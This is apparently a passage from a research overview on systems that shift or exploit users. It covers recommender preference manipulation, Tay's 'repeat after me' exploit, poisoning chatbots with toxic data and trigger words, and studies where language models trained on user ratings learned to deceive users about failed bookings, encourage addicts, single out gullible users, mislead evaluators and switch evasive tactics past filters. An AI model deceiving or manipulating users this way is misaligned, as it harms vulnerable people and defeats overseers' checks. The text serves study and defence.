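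### Shorter horizons and penalties for changing people

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why shortening the planning horizon only partly stops a recommender from learning to influence its users. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and makes slow influence less worthwhile, as in the music example. But it also prevents the system from learning about long-term harms. For example, clickbait gets the next click but erodes the user's trust, and only a system that counts later clicks can learn this. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

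Another option is to keep the long horizon and penalize the system for changing users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared shifts in each user's tastes with "safe shifts", which the designers trust not to be harmful. They used two baselines: the user's initial tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender. Their training objective adds the user's engagement with the chosen items to the value of those items according to each baseline.

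They tested this on simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect to be easier to satisfy. In some regions of taste, users choose more predictably, so a recommender gains engagement by moving people there. The table gives average totals for each recommender:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
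| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized far-sighted system got the most engagement, but from items that users would have found worthless by their original standards. The short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the far-sighted system kept users much closer to both baselines. It scored highest on the sum partly because it was trained on the sum, so the separate columns are more informative. The penalty reduced its engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. That loss leaves it below even the plain short-sighted system, and a company paid by advertisers might not accept it.

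A real company also cannot observe its users' tastes directly. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of what users had seen and chosen, and used it to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender. A penalized system trained on these predictions did almost as well, with a sum of 15.52. The network overestimated the sum for an unpenalized system, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but it still ranked the two systems correctly.

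The strength of the penalty also matters. In the music example, suppose the reward for each video is its current click probability plus the click probability it would have had at the start. Over ten videos, music scores 10.0 and commentary 9.9, so the system shows music. Over twenty, commentary scores higher, 21.9 to 20, because the gain from changing the user keeps growing. Doubling the weight on starting tastes would make music score higher at any length, but it would also make it hard for users to acquire new tastes.

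### Removing the incentive instead of the change

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, wanted a system that tries neither to change people's preferences nor to keep them fixed. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Political beliefs may be an example. A path-specific objective gives the system credit for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part.

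They illustrate this with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as though the person were still standing there, so pushing them doesn't increase the reward and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

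In the music example, a designer would score every video using the tastes the user would have had without the recommender's influence. If those are the starting tastes, commentary is always worth 0.3 and music 0.5, so the system shows music however long the horizon is.

Farquhar and colleagues tried three versions of the method on Krueger's toy news service, applying them to the scores that decide which recommenders get copied. All three slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time. Some drift remained because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them somewhat, and an accurate recommender shows them the same topics repeatedly. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that unintended side effects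 are unlikely to do much harm. Farquhar and colleagues say stability is hard to prove.

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, context swapping, which moves each recommender to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it never benefits from the changes it causes. It worked well in their simple games but failed in the news service. In Farquhar's rerun, it slowed the drift at first but later led to more drift.

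Path-specific objectives also require an estimate of what a user's tastes would have become. Experiments cannot establish this beyond a single step without further assumptions. One shortcut is to freeze a model of the user's preferences and reward the system for the engagement the model predicts. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change on their own. If a user becomes interested in politics after an election, a recommender with a frozen model would keep hiding political articles.

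### Which changes are legitimate

All of these remedies depend on a baseline, and choosing the baseline means deciding which version of a person should judge the result. Carroll and colleagues (2024) formalize this choice by giving each state of mind its own reward function. In their example, a user, Bob, does not want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one the system shows him −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. A system that maximizes the sum of these ratings will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

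Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him from being turned into a conspiracy theorist. But if he is already one when he starts using the system, the same rule would lead the system to keep him one, and even to convert him back if he changes his mind.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either rewards questionable influence in some cases or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. The most cautious objective allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

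The right answer depends on more than the numbers. Suppose Bob hates exercise until someone gets him to try it, and loves it afterwards. The ratings could be identical, yet many people would welcome the influence. Carroll and colleagues do not think this makes the problem hopeless, since people can help friends whose wishes change without needing a theory of how to do it. But a developer who sets a penalty on preference change is still making an ethical judgement.

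### How much of this happens on real platforms

Deployed recommenders have mostly optimized over short horizons. YouTube's system gave a video credit for only a few hours of later activity, which is probably too short to reward a slow change in someone's politics. This lowers the risk of deliberate-looking strategies like the one Kasirzadeh and Evans found, but doesn't remove it, because systems with short horizons also changed users in simulation and companies use longer-term results to choose between versions. Platforms have also been moving towards longer horizons.

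A more serious objection is that researchers invented how the simulated users behave. Krueger's users grow fonder of anything they see, while Kasirzadeh and Evans's partisans react against the other side's articles. A strategy that exploits one group would fail on the other, so both results depend on assumptions about psychology that neither study tested. The simulated users are also passive. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who deliberately consume less to protect their opinions, and identifies cases in which they end up better off.

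There is little evidence from real users. Ordinary A/B tests are poorly suited to finding these effects, according to *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025). Only a small group gets the new system, while everyone else's behaviour under the old one continues to shape the training data, so the test does not show what would happen after a full release. In a preregistered experiment with 1,500 participants, *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* found that changing how posts were sampled and ranked affected people's beliefs. This result is evidence that feeds can change people, but not that a system would learn to do so for reward.

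The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues comes closer to showing auto-induced distributional shift outside a simulation. People followed new accounts while on the ranked feed, and those accounts also changed their chronological feeds, which ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The ranking had changed the behaviour that X's systems could later learn from, though nothing in the study suggests that X's software had learned to do this because doing so improved its results.

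*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment in which the recommender itself appears to have changed. A large short-video platform wanted people to use it less at night, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% among the users who got the boost. Their engagement stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

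Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had shown some users too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed more celebrity videos. This resembles the accident in the music example, where a few random videos change what a short-sighted system shows from then on. But in their account the users already liked celebrity videos, so the system discovered a taste rather than creating one. They support this with evidence on which users responded and how their feeds changed. A platform that looked only at clicks would struggle to tell the two cases apart, because clicks on the newly shown videos would rise in either case.

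## Microsoft's Tay and users who steer a system that learns from them

Users can also change a system that learns from them, and some do it on purpose. The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later because it was posting racist and pro-Nazi messages. Much of Tay's worst output may have involved no training, although people often cite it as a warning about training on live users. Later experiments, including several at Meta, provide better evidence of what hostile users can do to a system that learns.

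### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft gave Tay the persona of a 19-year-old American woman and aimed it at 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States. It built the bot from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. The company promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. One of its developers told BuzzFeed the same on launch day, according to Reason.

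People soon began sending Tay racist and misogynistic messages, and Tay posted similar ones. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) put Tay's output at more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute, too many for staff to read before they went out. Microsoft deleted many of the worst and took the bot offline. Microsoft first said that "as it learns", some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and reflected how people were talking to it. A spokesperson then blamed users for a coordinated effort to "abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post and described a "coordinated attack" that had exploited a vulnerability in Tay.

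Tay came back online on 30 March, which Microsoft said was a mistake made during testing. Fortune (2016) reported that it tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* suggested that this may have been an automatic reply to anyone who wrote too often, and that Tay may have sent it to itself and kept answering.

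Microsoft had some reason to expect Tay's launch to go better. Tay resembled XiaoIce, the company's chatbot in China, which, according to press reports, had held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014 without a major incident. The two bots differed in language, platform and the rules on public speech, so the comparison can't show why Tay fared worse. But it does suggest that a good record with one group of users is weak evidence about how another group will behave.

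### Echoed, unprompted and unexplained tweets

MITRE (2020), a US research non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS classifies the attack on Tay as poisoning, which means corrupting the data a system trains on. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *Tay Poisoning*, the attackers were users of the message board 4chan, and conversations could directly influence the bot.

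The catalogue grew out of a framework that Microsoft released with MITRE and announced in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). A copy of that framework hosted by Hack Liberty says that Tay used its conversations with Twitter users as training data, and cites Lee's blog post as the source. The classification therefore seems to rest on Microsoft's own account.

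Critics at the time had a simpler explanation for many of the tweets, which was that users had told Tay to repeat them. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The first 4chan thread about Tay began at 11:00, and 4chan users trolled the bot for almost six hours without much effect. At about 16:50 someone discovered that Tay would post whatever text followed the words "repeat after me". Another user posted instructions on 4chan five minutes later.

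Thomas first wrote that Tay had absorbed and reused these phrases, but he withdrew the claim the same day because he could find no example of reuse. He also acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code. If he is right, Tay echoed the phrases without learning from them.

Observers disagreed about why Tay had this function. Fortune suggested that Microsoft had included it to engage people, as the makers of older chatbots did. Thomas suspected that developers had used it for testing and forgotten to remove it. In *Repeat After Me*, a post on flyingpenguin, the security writer Davi Ottenheimer endorsed Thomas's later theory that the function came from ALICE, an open-source library of fixed rules for chatbots.

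Tay also wrote offensive tweets that nobody had dictated. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied "It was made up". During an ordinary chat, it wrote that the comedian Ricky Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. Thomas thought this looked like a typical machine-generated sentence, which combines related words in the wrong context.

The machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity argued in *TayAndYou* that the bot was toxic before its public release. He found that one apparently witty reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and he expected the same of most of the replies that attracted attention. He thought it entirely possible that Tay had learned nothing after launch. He gave only a few examples, but Tay's inconsistency fits his explanation. Within 15 hours, it both called feminism a "cult" and wrote "i love feminism now". That looks more like a bot drawing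 on a mix of old tweets than one that users had turned toxic.

The remaining tweets are unexplained. Because Microsoft deleted so many, some survive only as screenshots that trolls chose to share, often without the messages that came before. Fortune quoted a deleted tweet that praised Hitler and called Donald Trump "the only hope we've got", but the text alone does not show whether a user had dictated it.

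Microsoft never disclosed how Tay composed its replies, whether conversations changed the model during those 16 hours, or where the "repeat after me" function came from. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version, called Tay a "search engine", though no one outside the company could check this. If so, Tay may have picked its replies from a store of existing text, and adding new conversations to that store would have changed its behaviour without changing its weights.

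Tay is strong evidence that hostile users can find a public bot's weakest feature within hours, but weak evidence about online learning. The main evidence that Tay learned from its users is Microsoft's own description of the bot, and six hours of trolling had little effect, which counts against it. Thomas quotes a clearer example from a developer whose chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after launch. According to the logs, one vitriolic user was responsible. The developer left the bot running, and months later it was much less racist but still had occasional lapses.

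### BlenderBot 3 and the search for trolls

Meta planned from the start for its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to learn after release. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) mention Tay to illustrate the hostile users they might face. Meta put the bot on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each message, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons. A separate program checked both the user's and the bot's messages, and the bot changed the subject if one looked unsafe.

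Meta did not update the model while people were talking to it. Shuster and colleagues explain in a footnote that they would train it in successive large batches. This gave them months to examine the data.

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested how misleading ratings from trolls affect a program that learns from simulated users to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user. Half of the users labeled everything correctly, and the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. The program's error rate was 4% when every user was honest and 31% when the trolls were included.

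The most effective filter evaluated users as well as individual messages. It trained a model on part of the data and used that model to predict the labels in the rest. If a user's labels disagreed with the predictions too often, the filter discarded everything from that user. Otherwise, it discarded only the labels that disagreed. This reduced the error rate to 12%, compared with 19% for the best filter that evaluated each message separately. Knowing exactly which labels were wrong would have reduced it to 8%.

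The filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28% against "gaslight trolls", who sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all safe. Ju and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same kind. A company that relies on such a filter is therefore most vulnerable to abuse that its honest users never encounter.

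*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports Meta's results from the real ratings. Meta collected more than 353,000 conversations, and about 30% of participants tried to provoke the bot or sent it toxic messages. The bot's replies were inappropriate 2.4% of the time in conversations with these participants and 0.6% of the time in the others.

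Much of the feedback seemed sincere, even from the hostile group, but it was not very accurate. Paid reviewers approved of 46% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate. A reward model trained only on users' ratings agreed with the reviewers 80.7% of the time, and filtering out suspicious users raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained on the reviewers' own ratings reached 88.8% with only about a quarter as many ratings. The test favoured that model, since reviewers also supplied the correct answers. Still, the modest gain from filtering suggests that trolls were not the main problem with users' ratings.

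The conversations were of little use without ratings. The reward model rated 83% of replies from a small version of the bot as good. Training the bot to imitate what users had written, the kind of learning people usually attribute to Tay, lowered that share to 79%. Training it towards replies the reward model rated as good and away from those it rated as bad raised the share to 90%.

In the final comparison, human evaluators rated 94.4% of the new full-sized model's replies good, up from 85.3% for the original. This is good evidence that deployment feedback can improve a chatbot when a company filters the data and pays reviewers to check it. But the comparison covers only one large update, and Ju and colleagues say they did not study whether errors would compound or correct themselves over repeated cycles.

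### How much a few hostile users can change

In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) simulated a company that periodically retrains its chatbot on conversations with users. Other chatbots played the honest and hostile users, because experiments on real people would have been impractical and ethically difficult. The two small models they tested were DD-BART, which they had trained on everyday dialogue, and an early version of BlenderBot, which Meta had trained on conversations chosen for traits such as empathy.

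The table shows how often each model gave a toxic reply after one round of retraining, under the type of attack that was most effective overall:

| Hostile share of conversations | DD-BART, ordinary messages | DD-BART, toxic messages | BlenderBot, ordinary messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
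| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

When only a few conversations were hostile, the bots mostly learned to answer abuse with abuse. Polite users would have noticed little change until a much larger share of conversations was hostile. BlenderBot was less affected, which Weeks and colleagues attribute to its more carefully chosen training data.

They also tested whether hostile users could make a bot give toxic replies only to messages containing a particular word. In the most successful trial, with 30% of conversations hostile, BlenderBot gave a toxic reply to 99.5% of messages containing the word and to fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. Testing before release would miss this unless a test message contained the word.

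Weeks and colleagues tried three defences, all of which rely on software that recognises toxic text. One removes toxic messages before training, another also screens the bot's replies, and the third labels the training messages as toxic or clean so that the operator can request clean replies. When attackers did not disguise their messages, bots with any of the three defences gave toxic replies to fewer than 1.5% of ordinary messages and at most 11% of toxic ones. When attackers reworded their messages to evade detection, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 18% of toxic messages and BlenderBot to 14%, even with the strongest defence, which also screens replies. The researchers did not test filters that assess users, the kind that worked best in Meta's study.

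In that experiment, hostile users wrote the text that the bot learned from. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a more limited attacker, a single user who can only write prompts and rate the model's own replies. They trained a small open language model on 1,800 examples of ordinary feedback and 200 simulated hostile ratings from such a user, then questioned it in contexts unlike those of the attack.

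One set of ratings promoted false claims about a made-up animal. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before training and up to 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a company that checked only general ability would not have noticed the problem.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. With the same amount of hostile feedback, the model returned to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were hostile, only 16% of its answers were false. Insecure code was an exception and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a claim that contradicts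 what it has learned. If so, users' ratings may strengthen an existing habit, such as flattery, more easily than they teach a model false facts.

In this study, the number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share, contrary to many developers' assumption that honest ratings will drown out a few bad ones. A hundred hostile ratings measurably affected the answers about financial news, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time when honest examples outnumbered hostile ones by 100 to 1. Hillel and colleagues suspect that honest ratings don't counteract the hostile ones, which all push the model in the same direction, because most honest ratings concern other subjects.

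A commercial service has far more ratings than this and may limit how much any one user's ratings count. The result also depends on the training method, since with a second common method the false claims appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice answers. A gap that large suggests that a developer's choice of method could provide some protection, though Hillel and colleagues call the two results comparable.

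### Pressure from users and pressure on users

In Tay's case and these experiments, hostile users pushed a system towards output they had chosen. Most other people would object to the result, and Microsoft noticed it within hours. Training on engagement or approval can cause harm without anyone intending it. OpenAI's explanation of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, does not involve hostile users. If some users respond most strongly to outrage or praise, training moves the system towards it, and the users it harms most may give it the best ratings.

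Filters designed to catch trolls offer little protection against honest users who reward flattery, and could make the problem worse. In the business-plan example, 80% of users who receive a flattering reply press thumbs-up. A model trained on those ratings would predict a thumbs-up for flattery. A filter like Meta's, which discards ratings that disagree with the prediction, would then remove the thumbs-down from the 20% who objected, and the average reward for flattery would rise from 0.8 to 1. Ju and colleagues designed the Meta filter for labels that have a correct answer. It can work because honest users mostly agree on what is unsafe, but most of them also like flattery.

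## A laboratory study of language models trained on simulated user ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a language model learns from honest users who reward harmful answers. They call a user gameable if a chatbot can get positive feedback from that user by harmful means, such as encouraging someone with a gambling problem to keep playing. Chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings learned to manipulate or deceive gameable users, in one setting even when only 2% of users were gameable.

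### Training on thumbs, round after round

The InstructGPT method requires people to compare several answers to the same prompt, but chat users mostly rate one answer at a time. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO makes good answers more likely and bad answers less likely than they are under a reference model, and it changes an answer's probability less once that probability has moved far from the reference model's.

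In each round, the current model holds 160 conversations, each with a different opening. A second language model plays the user and rates the replies from 1 to 10. The training software then updates the model on only twenty conversations, treating the ten best-rated as thumbs-up and the ten worst as thumbs-down. The updated model starts the next round. Williams and colleagues used this ranking because real users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, and their simulated users were bad at imitating that.

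Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It had already had safety training and behaved well at the start in almost every case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 openings for four settings:

| Setting | The user's situation | What simulated users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Tempted by drink, gambling, theft, violence and so on | Support for giving in | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
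| Booking | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To lie that the booking had worked, ignore the error or question the user's plan |
| Advice on risky acts | Unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Later replies, if the user had gone ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

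Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets wanted to take medicine from work and sell it. The trained model compared this to "a temporary loan" and advised her to watch the inventory closely so nobody would notice.

In the booking setting, a rating can be a poor proxy for the real outcome even when the user has no particular weakness. The user cannot see the tool's error message, so a false confirmation earns a good rating. The user might not learn until reaching the airport that the booking failed, long after giving that rating.

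### How a model can single out 2% of users

At first, every simulated user was gameable. Williams and colleagues thought this especially unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people would value a hard truth over encouragement. So they mixed gameable users with others who rated sound advice more highly. When only 2% were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

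A hypothetical example shows why training would lead a model to give harmful replies only to gameable users. Suppose these users make up 2% of the total, and a harmful reply raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 0.7 with them and lowers it by 0.7 with everyone else. Giving the harmful reply to everyone would change average approval by 0.02 × 0.7 − 0.98 × 0.7 = −0.672, so training would quickly discourage it. Giving it only to the 2% would raise average approval by 0.014. If approval started at 60%, the company would see it rise to 61.4%, which would look like an ordinary successful update because the average would not show where the gain came from.

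The gain is small, but the selection step can amplify it. About three of every 160 conversations would involve a gameable user. If an encouraging reply in one of them earns a near-perfect rating, that conversation can be among the ten that the software uses as good examples.

The model also needs a way to recognise the people it targets. In the main experiment, the chatbot had notes about each user, and the notes on gameable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. This made them easy to recognise, so Williams and colleagues tried other clues on a population that was half gameable. When the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target gameable users even faster. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. With no notes and only subtle differences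 in how people wrote, the model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two.

In the hardest version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could only tell them apart by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. With the invented numbers, a harmful reply earns a higher expected rating once the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, a weak clue is enough, but if 2% are, the model needs one at least 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. A chatbot that remembers past conversations is more likely to have such a clue.

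Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender also treated partisans and centrists differently, but it had to plan many steps ahead to do so. In this study, the ratings from one or two replies were enough.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it reasoned that it should validate the beliefs of a man addicted to methamphetamine "to keep him coming back to therapy", and then recommended a small hit. This reasoning is weak evidence of intent, because the researchers used an extreme prompt to draw out motives and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The results do suggest that developers who monitor written reasoning cannot count on finding harmful motives stated openly.

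### Tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues ran standard tests on the trained models. One sycophancy test measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one, and another measures whether it gives warmer feedback on a poem or argument that the user says they like. A toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original.

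The model had learned to behave badly in response to cues that the tests don't contain. But the behaviour also spread beyond the exact training situations. For example, the model trained on risky advice also lied consistently about failed bookings, which it had never trained on. Another language model, used as a judge, could recognise the blatant cases in therapy talk and politics when it read conversations like those in training, but outside testers would not normally have access to such conversations. The judge also often missed subtler manipulation.

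### Remedies that failed or backfired

As a first remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only slightly. The extra data did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy worked.

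The second was a filter in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read each conversation before training and removed those it judged harmful. The researchers tried filters based on a plain instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale, as well as a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. These often reduced harm, but none was clearly best. In therapy-style and political conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model being trained could still become consistently harmful by learning from borderline ones that got through.

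In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie that a booking had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It did so even though the researchers had told the filter that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deception. The new behaviour is arguably harder to detect, because users who decide not to travel may never learn that the tool failed, whereas those given a false confirmation will eventually discover the lie.

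This closely resembles Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, and it appeared in a small model after only a few rounds of training. Models trained without a filter also questioned users' plans at times, so the filter did not cause the model to invent the tactic. Once lying was no longer rewarded, training favoured another evasion that the model already used.

According to *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), later researchers have tried adding signals based on a model's monitoring of itself and rewards that specifically target deception. A reward that penalises false statements might still miss a true remark about the weather.

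### How far the results carry

Williams and colleagues simulated the users and decided what those users would like. They acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting people who take the harmful option have a good experience. The researchers aimed to show that manipulation can emerge from training on user ratings, and they did not estimate how often it would. They did not test real users because repeated releases would have been expensive and the settings raise ethical problems.

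The researchers also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method and expect longer horizons to make manipulation more effective once the methods improve, though the study provides no evidence for this.

Google's Gemma-2 models also became much more harmful, with less tuning of the training settings. The largest has 27 billion weights, compared with Llama's 8 billion, so the Llama model's small size is less of a concern. But frontier models are far larger and have had more safety training.

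Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Half of the simulated users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others. In therapy talk, larger models tended to exploit users less (a rank correlation of −0.84, where −1 would mean that ordering the models by size exactly reverses their order by exploitation). In advice and politics, larger models tended to exploit users more (0.81 and 0.72).

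Differences in the chatbots' instructions and in the clues about users explained much of the reversal. The therapy chatbot's instructions cast it as a therapist and stated that some users were vulnerable, and larger models were more cautious in response. In the advice setting, the model had to infer from a message's tone that the user wanted validation, and larger models were also better at this. When Eshuijs and colleagues gave the advice chatbot the therapist role, added explicit descriptions of the users and removed the differences in writing style, the results came close to those in the therapy setting. The same model could therefore be safe to train on user ratings in one product and unsafe in another.

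Eshuijs and colleagues also used a different training method, GRPO, which compares five replies to the same message and reinforces the better ones. A harmful reply that the model almost never gives is unlikely to be among the five. The ranking step in Williams and colleagues' method selects from 160 conversations, so even one rare reply can enter the training data if it is rated highly. Safety training, which makes harmful replies rare, therefore offers more protection under GRPO. When Eshuijs and colleagues trained two mid-sized models without safety training, both became about as exploitative in therapy conversations as the smallest chatbots.

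That protection was hard to measure in advance. Three Qwen models of different sizes showed no exploitation at first, but by the end of training the smallest of the three was more exploitative than two even smaller models. Most safety tests did not predict which models would become exploitative, but a sycophancy test was a strong predictor in the advice setting. Eshuijs and colleagues did not test a population in which only 2% of users were gameable, so it is unclear whether GRPO would find such a small group.

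### Misleading real evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a related experiment with real people. The researchers trained models offline with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approach behind InstructGPT. One model answered two-choice questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Then 35 experienced readers had up to three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and 10 programming students had up to ten minutes to judge each program.

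People approved of the trained models' output more often, but the models had barely become more accurate. The table compares the models before and after training. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were mistaken | Wrong output that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
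| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple checks that people tried. The judges spent as much time on the trained models' output as before, so they had not become careless.

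Carroll, who co-led the study of simulated users, later challenged this result with Chandna and Fluri. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that much of the effect came from flaws in the training setup. The code cut the texts so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model was never given the texts. When they supplied the full texts and switched to a newer model that reasoned step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, without the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell.

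The critics reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with human judges. The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts, but in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of their critique, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of that effect. In a reply included there, Wen and colleagues defend the design, saying that many companies also have to shorten their training texts and that real people with little time cannot check a long article either.

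The reply is more convincing about the judges than about the model. A chatbot's users often cannot check its answers, so a reward model that cannot check them is a reasonable stand-in. But a model that cannot see the text cannot earn its reward by answering correctly. In the booking setting, too, the tool always fails, so no honest reply can deliver a booking. In therapy talk, by contrast, Eshuijs and colleagues found that larger models earned high ratings with replies that were much less harmful, partly by asking the user questions. Training on ratings seems most likely to produce deception when honest answers cannot score well. Developers can sometimes fix this by repairing the tool or supplying the missing text, but some users will still want to be told that bad news is false.

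### Ratings from real conversations

The 2% figure was an assumption, and no one has measured the true share of gameable users. The closest evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, replacing the user's moral judgement or making personal decisions for them. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs, the most common of the three severe risks.

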